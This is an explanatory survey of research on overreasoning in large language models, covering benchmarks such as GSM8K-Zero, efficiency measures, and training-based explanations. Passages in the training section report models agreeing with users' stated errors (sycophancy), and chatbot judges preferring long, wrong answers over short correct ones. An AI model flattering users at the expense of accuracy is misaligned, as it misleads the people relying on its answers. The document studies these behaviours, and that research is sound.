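# Overreasoning in large language models

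## What overreasoning is and what might cause it

Large language models sometimes reason at length about questions that need almost no reasoning. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. In the paper's March 2025 test, Alibaba's QwQ-32B took 19 seconds to reply and DeepSeek-R1 took 42. Both answered correctly, but they kept reasoning after reaching the correct answer early on.

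Overreasoning is reasoning beyond what the answer needs. Most research papers call it "overthinking". Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *DNR Bench*, prefer "over-reasoning", a term that a 2024 paper had already used for needless calculation on questions that state their own answer. Among its harms, Sui and colleagues stress lost efficiency, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) focuses on models that reason in loops and may reach a wrong answer. It is useful to distinguish harmless overreasoning, which uses extra time and computing but leaves a correct answer unchanged, from harmful overreasoning, which replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

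### Reasoning as text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It produces them one at a time, and each one takes computation, so researchers usually measure the amount of reasoning in tokens. Companies also charge by the token. Sui and colleagues put the price of OpenAI's o1 model at $60 per million generated tokens in early 2025.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before or with its answer. At first users had to ask for one, often by adding "let's think step by step" to a question, and doing so made answers to multi-step problems more accurate. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's o1 popularized reasoning models in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later. Raschka also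 cautions that "reasoning" here means only that the model writes intermediate text that works through the task, and doesn't imply that it thinks as a human does.

A wordy final answer is a different fault from overreasoning. A model may write two thousand tokens of reasoning and then answer in one word, or it may reason briefly and then answer with headings, caveats and a restatement of the question. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to state which part of the output they count, since reported token totals can combine the reasoning and the answer. The two are hard to separate in models without a distinct reasoning phase, because the chain of thought and the answer are one text.

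Useful checking is harder to distinguish from overreasoning, because a check that confirms an answer looks the same whether or not it was needed. Adding up a long bill twice is worthwhile if the first total could easily have been wrong, even when the second total matches. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites research in which models rarely changed their answers when they re-examined their work. The same research found that including such passages in the training text made a model's first attempt more accurate, so the habit may help in training even where it adds little to a given reply. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) considers another defence, that solving an easy problem in several ways can deepen understanding. This defence applies only when the model tries a new approach,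 not when it repeats an earlier one.

Underthinking is the opposite fault, in which a model reasons too little, or drops a promising line too early, on a question that needs more. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for both faults. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which lets users switch reasoning on or off, solved 14% of the hard puzzles and competition mathematics problems with reasoning off and 52.4% with it on. The paper also tested published methods for shortening reasoning, in six pairings of a method with a model. Accuracy on the hard problems fell in five of the six pairings, once by 13 percentage points.

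### Three yardsticks for "unnecessary"

To call reasoning unnecessary one needs some idea of how much would have been enough. Researchers have three ways of getting one.

The simplest method is to write a question that contains its own answer. For example, the writer might give the price of a train ticket as 12 dollars, add some details about the journey, and then ask what the ticket costs. Any calculation is unnecessary, so nobody has to estimate the right amount of reasoning. But people seldom ask such questions, and a careful reader might well suspect a trick and look twice. The method also doesn't cover the many ordinary questions, such as the one about 0.9 and 0.11, that take a small step of work but not 42 seconds of it.

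A broader test is whether another model gets the same question right with far fewer tokens. If it does, the first model presumably did not need the rest. Bamgbose and colleagues divided a model's token count by that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, and found ratios of up to 70 on prompts that people find easy. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, counted the tokens a model used beyond the shortest correct answer that any of their models gave to the same question. On three sets of fairly demanding questions, QwQ-32B averaged 11,248 excess tokens, against 354 for Llama-3.2-1B, a small conventional model from Meta. Aggarwal and colleagues kept only questions that a separate model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, such as how many centimetres there are in a steel rod one metre long. Most reasoning models still wrote more than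 1,300 tokens of reasoning per question. Counts ranged from 154, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to 3,303, for Magistral Small from the French company Mistral. Good conventional models scored about as well with no separate reasoning.

But the result depends on which models are compared. Adding one terse model to the set that Pu and colleagues used can raise the measured excess of all the others, even though none of them has changed. The shortest correct answer may also be a lucky guess, or come from a model that had memorised the fact. Aggarwal and colleagues count only tokens marked as reasoning, so a conventional model scores zero even if it works through the whole problem in its answer.

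*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) avoids some of this by comparing each model with itself, with reasoning on and off, using only questions the model already gets right with reasoning off. It found that how much reasoning is unnecessary depends on the model's size. On simple tasks, reasoning brought the largest gains to models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and stopped helping in larger ones. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern on easy general questions, where reasoning raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model they tested by 3.7 percentage points and that of the largest by 0.2.

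The third yardstick stays within a single chain of thought and locates the point at which the model could already have answered correctly. The usual tool is the forced answer: researchers cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer at once. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, define the reasoning a question needs as the shortest opening stretch after which the forced answer is right. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut each chain at many points and forced 16 answers at every one, which gave them an accuracy for each point instead of a single hit or miss. Write L(k) for the number of tokens up to step k, n for the last step, and k\* for the earliest step at which accuracy reaches its maximum. The surplus share of the reasoning is then

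1 − L(k\*) / L(n).

This share averaged 64.3% across six open models from 2025 on questions in mathematics, science and programming. It was 78.8% on the easier of the two mathematics sets and 57.2% on the harder. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a variant of this measure that does not require knowing the correct answer. It marks the earliest step at which a model's trial answer matches its final answer, right or wrong. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after that step.

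All of these figures were calculated in hindsight. The researchers had the finished chain of thought, and for the 64.3% they also had the correct answers. A model halfway through a problem has neither, so reaching the right answer does not give it grounds to stop. A single forced answer to a question with four options will also be right a quarter of the time by guessing. Guan and colleagues found that when the same model answered the same question twice, the surplus share differed by 20 percentage points on average. Some of the reasoning after the marker may also be useful checking. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the first verified correct answer as a boundary but does not assume that everything after it is redundant. The 64.3% should be read with the same caution, and it can also err in the other direction, since it counts any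 padding before the marker as needed.

### How training shapes a model's answers

The candidate explanations for overreasoning all concern how developers train these models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from curated examples of requests and good replies. In preference training, which comes next, it learns from pairs of replies to the same request, each labeled with the reply human raters preferred.

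The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first use raters' comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which can then score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Because the scores are based on the raters' comparisons, the language model may pick up the raters' weaknesses along with their judgement.

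Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of raters. The program checks the final answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running tests on code, and rewards it if it is correct. Raschka explains that in the training of DeepSeek-R1, only the final answer and its format earned a reward, and the chain of thought was neither rewarded nor penalized.

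Distillation means training one model, the student, on the written outputs of another, the teacher. Several of the models that Bamgbose and colleagues tested were distilled from DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought. A student can pick up the teacher's overreasoning along with its skill, but this doesn't explain why the teacher overreasons.

Sycophancy is fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often measure it by putting a wrong opinion in the prompt and counting how often the model agrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which models agreed with the user's error 63.7% of the time when the user simply stated it as a belief, averaged over seven model families. The definition doesn't involve length, and Wu and colleagues point out that an assistant can be sycophantic in a single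 sentence. Sycophancy can therefore explain overreasoning only if users like the look of effort, or if training has left the model acting as if they do.

### What each explanation predicts

If overreasoning is a way of pleasing the user, the amount of reasoning should follow the user's cues, growing when the user seems to want thoroughness and shrinking when the user asks for brevity. Aggarwal and colleagues found that telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their reasoning on easy questions by 23%, from 1,493 tokens to 1,147, with no loss of accuracy, and that adding "let's think step by step" lengthened it by about 10%. These changes are consistent with sycophancy, but also with plain obedience, and the models still used more than a thousand tokens when directly asked to keep their reasoning down. A better test would use cues that contain no instruction, such as signs that the user is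 an expert, is worried, or admires hard work.

A second possibility is length bias in the reward model, which means that it scores longer answers higher than their quality warrants. If so, longer answers should win comparisons even when they are wrong, and padding a reply with empty sentences should raise its score. A language model trained on such scores would tend to write long answers for everyone, including people who had shown no wish for them. Chatbots that were not trained to reason should have the same fault.

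If reinforcement learning on checked answers causes overreasoning, reasoning should get longer during training, even with no user or human judgement involved. A correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 5,000, so extra reasoning increases the reward when it rescues a hard problem and doesn't reduce it on an easy one. Sui and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a prototype of DeepSeek-R1, did write longer responses as its training went on, while its test scores rose. This is weak evidence on its own, because hard problems may need longer reasoning. Longer reasoning becomes overreasoning when the model carries the habit over to easy problems.

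If it does carry over, easy questions that resemble training problems should trigger it. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern. Models reasoned much longer on easy questions with numerical answers than on others, even though many of these questions asked for simple facts. The researchers suspect that the heavy use of mathematics in training is the cause. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question also lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Neither feature seems to indicate that a user wants more reasoning.

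The explanations can overlap. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them and answers that look thorough, and a reward model trained on their choices would then score both higher. In that case, sycophancy is partly a product of preference training, and a finding that RLHF made a model reason longer would not distinguish between the first two explanations.

The size of that part is still uncertain, but recent results suggest that it is smaller than many researchers had assumed. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after every training stage of three open models, using three tests. After instruction tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*,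 found two behaviours with separate origins. Deference to a claim in the prompt was present in every model immediately after pretraining. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version with later training. The two studies are compatible because later training includes both instruction tuning and preference training.

Identifying the cause of overreasoning therefore requires finding out what the extra reasoning responds to, as well as which stage of training produced it. If the model is responding to the user, then changing what the user seems to want, while keeping the question the same, should change how long the model reasons. If the extra reasoning is a habit learned from rewards, its length should depend on the form of the question and the model's training, and should stay about the same whoever is asking.

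## Questions that already contain their answer

Chatbots overreasoned even before OpenAI's o1 popularized reasoning models. In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave seven chatbots from 2023 mathematics questions that each state their own answer, so no calculation is needed. Four of the seven did arithmetic in most of their replies, and the user had to read through it. Chiang and Lee worried that this wasted time and money and might convince users that an easy question was hard.

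### Making the questions

GSM8K is a public collection of school math word problems, each of which gives some facts and then asks for a quantity the reader has to work out. Chiang and Lee deleted the final question, picked a number at random from the remaining text, and had ChatGPT write a new question with that number as its answer.

In one problem, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years. Each ship carries twice as many people as the last, and over three hundred years the monster has eaten 847 people. The original question was how many people were on the first ship, which takes some algebra. The new question is how many people the monster has eaten over three hundred years.

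GPT-4 then answered the new questions, and Chiang and Lee discarded any where its answer differed from the chosen number. They started with 3,500 problems and ended with 2,978 questions, which they named GSM8K-Zero.

Chiang and Lee detected needless calculation with a program that marked a reply as redundant if it contained a mathematical operator such as ×, + or =. This measure is crude because it treats a single sum the same as a page of algebra and misses needless reasoning written entirely in words.

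### What the chatbots replied

Chiang and Lee asked each model each question once, with no further instructions. The table shows the share of replies that contained arithmetic, and the accuracy of replies without and with arithmetic.

| Model | Replies with arithmetic | Accuracy without arithmetic | Accuracy with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 11.7% | 100% | 100% |
| PaLM (Google) | 29.2% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
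| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude-2 (Anthropic) | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (Meta) | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat (Meta) | 88.3% | 86.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (Meta) | 88.6% | 80.2% | 36.3% |

GPT-4's perfect accuracy is uninformative because Chiang and Lee had already removed every question it got wrong. Its low rate of arithmetic may also be partly due to this filter.

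The sea-monster question led to both harmless and harmful overreasoning. GPT-4 solved the equation X + 2X + 4X = 847 to find that the first ship carried 121 people, worked out the other two, and added all three to get back to 847. ChatGPT assumed the first ship carried one person, applied the formula for a doubling series, and concluded that the monster had eaten about 2.03 × 10⁹⁰ people.

In another question, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and the model is asked how many slices a large pizza has. Llama-2-70b-chat added 32 and 16 and replied that Albert can eat 48 slices. Chiang and Lee found that in most redundant replies, as in this one, the model worked out all the unknown quantities in the story, although the question asked for none of them.

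Some of these replies may have a simpler explanation. GSM8K is public, so the models' training data may have included the same stories with the original questions attached. A model that answers the deleted question could be repeating a solution from that data. Chiang and Lee saw the same pattern with problems from GSM8K's test set, but those are also public.

In five of the models, accuracy was much lower when the reply contained arithmetic. Some of these replies contained calculation errors, and others contained invented facts. When a question stated that Tara's father attended 90% of her games in the first year and then asked for that percentage, Llama-2-13b-chat made up a total of ten games and answered 50%. PaLM was an exception because it often gave its answer first and then explained it with arithmetic, so a mistake in the arithmetic could not affect the answer.

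But the gap doesn't prove that the arithmetic caused the errors, since a confusing question could lead to both. One author checked 250 questions by hand, and the pair estimated that about 85% of GSM8K-Zero is valid. The other questions were ambiguous, were labelled with the wrong answer, or did need a calculation. About 30% of the questions ChatGPT got wrong were faulty in one of these ways, compared with 11% of those it got right.

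Faulty questions can't explain the high rates of arithmetic. Even if every faulty question had led to a calculation, the resulting rate would be only about 15%, and every model except GPT-4 was far above this. Chiang and Lee add that the accuracy gap also remains without these questions. This is clearly true for the Llama-2 models. If every faulty question had led to both a calculation and a wrong answer, removing those questions would still leave the Llama-2 gaps above 30 percentage points, but it would shrink ChatGPT's gap from 36 points to about 8 and eliminate Claude-2's.

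### Permission to skip the steps

Chiang and Lee then added a sentence to each question for the five models with the most redundant replies, telling them they could answer without step-by-step reasoning if the question was simple enough.

| Model | Replies with arithmetic, before and after | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1% → 25.7% | 79.7% → 83.6% |
| Claude-2 | 74.7% → 40.7% | 88.4% → 88.5% |
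| Llama-2-70b-chat | 80.3% → 54.4% | 54.5% → 73.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 88.3% → 45.8% | 39.9% → 65.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 88.6% → 32.7% | 41.4% → 68.3% |

The Llama-2 models became much more accurate, which suggests that needless arithmetic had been causing errors. Claude-2 dropped almost half of its arithmetic without becoming more accurate, so most of what it dropped was probably harmless.

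Chiang and Lee conclude that the models can identify some of the questions as easy, but can't always determine when steps are necessary. The first claim is less certain than the second because every question in the set was meant to be easy. A model that treated the added sentence as a request for short answers, regardless of difficulty, would have produced the same drop. A proper test would add the sentence to a mixture of easy and hard questions and check whether the steps disappear only from the easy ones.

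*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on whether models can tell that a question is easy. The study tested 28 reasoning models on 422 very simple questions, such as how many minutes equal 120 seconds. Many replies began with a remark on the difficulty, for instance that the problem looked simple. Yet in 18 of the 23 models compared, replies that began by calling the question easy were longer than that model's average. The mix of questions may explain part of this, because such remarks were most common on reasoning questions, which drew the longest replies anyway.

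Zhang and colleagues also examined two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a simple classifier to separate easy questions from hard ones using only the model's internal state at the end of the question, then tested it on mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. For the larger model, the classifier labeled 28% of level 1 problems and 91% of level 5 problems as difficult. So information about difficulty is present before the model writes anything, even though the model doesn't reliably use it to keep easy replies short.

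Instructions have had mixed success with reasoning models. Bamgbose and colleagues added instructions to their own trick questions, including arithmetic problems with a flaw that the model should point out. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the instructions raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the flawed problems from zero to 76%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high effort, stayed at zero. The instructions described the desired behaviour, including when to decline to answer, so they gave more help than Chiang and Lee's single sentence.

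*Thinking Inertia* (2026) went further and tested models by telling them to give only the answer. In Qwen models of three sizes, reasoning was easiest to suppress on yes-or-no questions and hardest on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Genuine GSM8K problems do need a few steps, so some of this persistence is reasonable. But the pattern also fits Chiang and Lee's suggestion that instruction tuning teaches models to work step by step on anything that looks like a math problem.

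### Chatbots in place of reward models

Chiang and Lee's main explanation was length bias in RLHF. They had no access to the reward models behind ChatGPT or Llama-2, so they used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as substitutes. They reasoned that a model trained to score well with a reward model should have learned its preferences. Some developers were also already using these two chatbots' judgements to train new reward models.

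The long answers were about 200 ChatGPT replies that contained needless arithmetic. Roughly half were correct, and one of the authors checked them by hand. The study paired each reply with a short correct answer, "The answer is" followed by the number. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then judged which answer in each pair was better, once in each order, in case they favoured whichever came first.

When both answers were correct, both judges preferred the long one. When the long answer was wrong, ChatGPT still consistently preferred it, but GPT-4 chose the short, correct answer in 61% of cases and the long, wrong one in 34%. Chiang and Lee got similar results with long answers written by Llama-2.

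Choosing a wrong answer over a right one a third of the time is a serious fault in a judge, but the comparison put the short answers at a disadvantage. Chiang and Lee used judging instructions from earlier work, which listed depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy, although they also told the judges to ignore length. The short answers were bare templates with no detail, and the judges often criticized them for this. The judges may have been rewarding explanation, even bad explanation, rather than length. A fairer comparison would have used short answers that quoted the relevant line of the question.

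The judges were also chatbots rather than reward models, and a chatbot's stated preference may differ from the reward scores used to train it. Other researchers have since tested reward models for length bias.

One result in the paper's appendix suggests that RLHF is not the whole explanation. Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots trained without RLHF, also wrote redundant replies in 40% of cases, not far below ChatGPT's rate and well above GPT-4's. They may have learned to do this indirectly, because both were trained on text written by OpenAI's models. Even so, a model can evidently learn to write redundant replies without a reward model of its own.

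The study doesn't test sycophancy. The prompts gave no sign of who the user was or what the user hoped to see, apart from the sentence that allowed short answers.

### The same questions on reasoning models

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, used GSM8K-Zero to test four reasoning models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured reply length but did not repeat the arithmetic count, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for the 2023 chatbots.

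All four models wrote more on GSM8K-Zero than on ordinary GSM8K problems, which require calculation. Qwen3-32B averaged 1,854 tokens on GSM8K-Zero and 1,681 on the ordinary problems, and the smallest of the distilled models averaged 1,070 and 591. All four were also less accurate on GSM8K-Zero. The least accurate, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, got 72.9% right, compared with 94.2% on the ordinary problems.

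One of its replies suggests why the easier questions took longer. The model was told that Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and babysat for 50 minutes yesterday, then asked how many minutes Weng babysat. Its reply reached 50 early on but continued to 476 tokens, raising the possibilities that the model had missed something, that the question was a trick, and that a second question about Weng's earnings was coming.

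Peng and colleagues had another language model judge this 32-billion-parameter model's replies, and the judge classed 92% of them as overthinking. That figure is hard to interpret because the judge also classed more than 80% of the replies to ordinary GSM8K problems as overthinking.

Peng and colleagues then added an instruction to check whether any information was missing and, if not, to answer in as few tokens as possible. Replies became shorter in all four models, and the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 89.6%. The models still averaged between 392 and 542 tokens to copy out a number. Peng and colleagues attribute the rechecking to deference to the user, comparing the models to people who doubt themselves because they depend on others' approval, but they didn't vary anything about the user. The instruction also combined a check of the question with a request for brevity, so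 we can't tell which of the two caused the improvement.

GSM8K-Zero is limited by how odd its questions are. Zhang and colleagues found that four small conventional models averaged 78% on it, compared with 87% on ordinary GSM8K problems, and concluded that questions that look trivial to people can be difficult for models. They wrote their own 422 questions to be natural and free of traps, and kept only those that the same four models answered correctly every time. Reasoning models still overreasoned on these questions, averaging 578 tokens per reply, almost 14 times as many as the small conventional models.

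## Thirteen solutions to two plus three

Reasoning models introduced a new form of overreasoning, in which a model solves the same problem several times. Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for the sum of 2 and 3. It gave 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first was correct and took 39 tokens. Later ones counted objects, checked the answer by subtraction, set up an equation, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. A preview version of DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens on the same question, adding apples, counting fingers and moving along a number line. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this sum as conventional models.

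Chen and colleagues posted the study in December 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. It introduced two measures of wasted reasoning, which researchers can use to compare models on whole sets of questions.

### Two measures of efficiency

Both measures start by dividing a reply into solutions, stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. Chen and colleagues used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to divide the replies.

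Outcome efficiency is the share of a reply's tokens that the model had used when it first reached the correct answer. For the sum of 2 and 3, this is 39/901, or 4.3%. For a set of N questions, it is the average

(1/N) × Σ sᵢ Fᵢ / Tᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in reply i, Fᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer, and sᵢ is 1 if the reply contains a correct solution and 0 if it doesn't. Replies without a correct solution therefore score zero, and a model's score falls with its errors as well as with its repetitions. A conventional model that gives one solution per question has an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy.

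Process efficiency is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new strategy. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, which first appeared in solutions 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 12. Adding up the tokens in those seven solutions gives

(39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59) / 901 = 323/901 = 35.8%.

This measure is generous because it counts any new strategy as efficient, whether or not it was worth trying. Solution 9 qualifies even though adding 2 and 3 doesn't require a different number system. A model that found 13 different ways to do the sum would score close to 100%.

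### More rounds on easier problems

The main test sets ranged in difficulty from ASDIV, a collection of elementary school word problems, to MATH500, a set of 500 high school competition problems. Chen and colleagues report two slightly different sets of results for QwQ-32B-Preview. The table uses the set they later compare with results from a retrained version of the model.

| Test set and model | Accuracy | Solutions per reply | Tokens per reply | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
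|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV: Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6% | 1.0 | 167 | 95.6% | 100% |
| ASDIV: Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3% | 1.0 | 210 | 96.3% | 100% |
| ASDIV: QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| MATH500: Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4% | 1.0 | 575 | 75.4% | 100% |
| MATH500: Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.8% | 1.0 | 562 | 86.8% | 100% |
| MATH500: QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
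| MATH500: DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 93.4% | 2.8 | 2,169 | 58.9% | 76.0% |

On ASDIV, QwQ used three and a half times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-Math, a conventional model, and was 0.6 percentage points more accurate. On MATH500, it used just over four times as many and was 6.2 points more accurate, so the extra reasoning helped more on the harder problems. The table also shows that the reply about 2 and 3 was an extreme case, since QwQ's outcome efficiency on ASDIV was about ten times as high as in that reply.

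When a reply contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. In their ICML presentation, Chen and colleagues gave a more cautious figure of over 85%. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the reply.

Both reasoning models wrote more solutions for easier problems in MATH500, which grades difficulty from level 1 to level 5. QwQ averaged 3.75 solutions on levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 on levels 4 and 5, while DeepSeek-R1-Preview averaged 3.35 and 2.7. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, because solutions to harder problems were longer.

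These differences are less than one solution per reply. The models solved nearly everything about three times, from school exercises to competition problems. This looks more like a fixed habit than a response to doubt about the answer, which would fit the explanations based on training. But Chen and colleagues didn't vary what the user seemed to want or compare models at different stages of training, so we can't tell from their results where the habit came from.

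### Whether the repeats are worth their cost

Solving a problem again can deepen understanding only if the new solution takes a different approach, so Chen and colleagues calculated how often the solution at each position in a reply used a strategy that had not appeared earlier. Third solutions did so more than 45% of the time, but fourth solutions mostly did so less than 30% of the time. On every test set except ASDIV, second solutions were less likely than third ones to use a new strategy, because the models often repeated their first method before trying another.

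This is a good answer to the claim that the repeats deepen understanding, but a weaker one to the claim that they catch mistakes, since redoing a calculation by the same method can still reveal a slip. The 92% figure is more relevant to the second claim, because it implies that a later solution was the first to get it right in up to 8% of the replies with a correct answer. That share is small, but larger than QwQ's lead over Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500. Further solutions also carry a risk of harmful overreasoning.

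A practical way to test how much reasoning is unnecessary is to stop the model early with a rule that doesn't rely on the correct answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* compared several such rules on difficult mathematics and science questions. One rule stopped the model when successive trial answers agreed. It cut the number of tokens generated by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an Alibaba reasoning model, by 91%, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Evidently a model can repeat a wrong answer before correcting it.

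The paper's own method tests for an answer when the reasoning starts to repeat itself. A small model compares each step with the one before, and when the two are similar enough, the method makes the reasoning model give a trial answer. It stops the reasoning if that model is confident and gives the same answer at the next repetition. Across five models, this saved 26.2% of the tokens, roughly half of what looks unnecessary in hindsight, without lowering average accuracy.

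### Training a model to check once

Chen and colleagues also tried to train the habit out of QwQ, using only its own replies. They generated ten replies to each problem in a public mathematics dataset and discarded the incorrect ones. The shortest correct reply to a problem averaged 1,051 tokens, less than half the average of 2,259 for the longest.

They then built pairs of replies for preference training. The rejected reply in each pair was the longest of the ten. To make the preferred reply, they cut the others off after the second correct solution, leaving one check in each, and chose the shortest result. They trained the model with SimPO, which makes replies like the preferred one more likely and replies like the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. The table shows the results.

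| Test set | Tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Solutions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 742 → 382 | 96.9% → 96.8% | 3.5 → 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 773 → 417 | 94.8% → 96.0% | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| MATH500 | 2,408 → 1,331 | 93.0% → 92.8% | 3.2 → 1.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 9,481 → 5,155 | 46.7% → 43.3% | 2.6 → 1.7 |

Chen and colleagues report a 48.6% token saving on MATH500, although the counts in their table work out to 44.7%. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the fall in accuracy there amounts to one problem.

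They also tested other ways to choose the preferred reply. Keeping only the first correct solution, with no check, reduced MATH500 replies to 1,016 tokens but lowered accuracy to 91.0%. Keeping further solutions only as long as each used a new strategy gave 91.8%. A plain check therefore did at least as well as a new strategy, but the gaps are only five to nine problems out of 500 and could be due to chance.

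The retrained model still solved almost every problem about twice, including the elementary school ones. Its reasoning was shorter, but it hadn't learned to save its checking for problems that needed it. The experiment also shows that preference training can shorten reasoning when the preferred examples are short.

### Checking, exploring and basic arithmetic

Later studies looked more closely at what the extra text consists of. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* first compared 14 reasoning models with and without reasoning, and found that they took five to twenty times as long on simple questions when they reasoned. On the easiest ASDIV problems, reasoning lengthened the replies of Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, from 47 words to 320 and raised its accuracy from 97.4% to 100%. On GSM8K, reasoning made its replies about nine times as long, but accuracy rose more, from 74.8% to 91.5%.

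The researchers then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split the reasoning of four large models into "sub-thoughts", each of which proposes an answer. Gemini also labeled how each sub-thought related to earlier ones, for instance as a check, a correction or a return to an abandoned path. The researchers used these labels to draw a graph for every reply, with a point for each distinct answer and lines showing how the model moved between them. They then combined the graphs for similar questions.

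Replies with at least three different intermediate answers followed two patterns, which the researchers call "Explorer" and "Late Landing". Qwen3-235B tended to be an Explorer: it kept proposing alternatives, and the correct answer could appear at any stage, even near the beginning. The other three models, including Qwen3-32B, usually fit Late Landing, moving towards the correct answer step by step and then checking it repeatedly. The researchers conclude that too much exploration and too much checking are the main drivers of overreasoning, but this doesn't explain why models explore and check so much.

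The same study shows that the value of a check depends on the model. On questions that required counting across hundreds or thousands of days, the researchers stopped each model after two checks in a row. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 62.2%, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. With a third check, Qwen3-32B's accuracy recovered to 80.2%, using about 40% fewer words than its full reasoning. These date questions were much harder than 2 plus 3, so the results don't show how many checks a model needs for an easy sum.

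Models can also recheck their work before they have an answer. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) applied outcome efficiency to problems about networks of connected points. Models seldom wrote much after reaching the correct answer, but they spent a substantial part of their reasoning rechecking earlier steps. Outcome efficiency misses this excess because it comes before the first correct answer.

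*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic task, such as adding, sorting and finding an average. A program generated new problems, so models couldn't have memorised the answers. The most informative comparison is between versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 with and without extra training in reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per reply |
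|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.5% | 6,781 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6% | 292 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% | 3,172 |

Reasoning training made the full-sized model less accurate and the small one much more accurate. This fits the earlier finding that smaller models gain most from reasoning on simple tasks. Srivastava and colleagues write that reasoning models use about 18 times as many tokens as standard ones, but the averages they quote match only one pair in the table, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Phi-4. The ratio for the two small models is about 11.

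Some of these tasks are also harder than they sound. The lists contained up to 64 numbers, and a multiplication problem could involve eight numbers of up to three or four digits each. Few people could do that without writing down the steps, so part of the extra length was probably useful. When Srivastava and colleagues limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. But raising the reasoning effort setting on GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models did not improve accuracy.

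The additional training probably caused the difference in length between the Phi-4 models. All the models received the same kinds of problem and the same instructions, so a difference in what the user seemed to want can't explain why one version wrote 16 times as much as another. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training mattered or whether it taught the model to look thorough.
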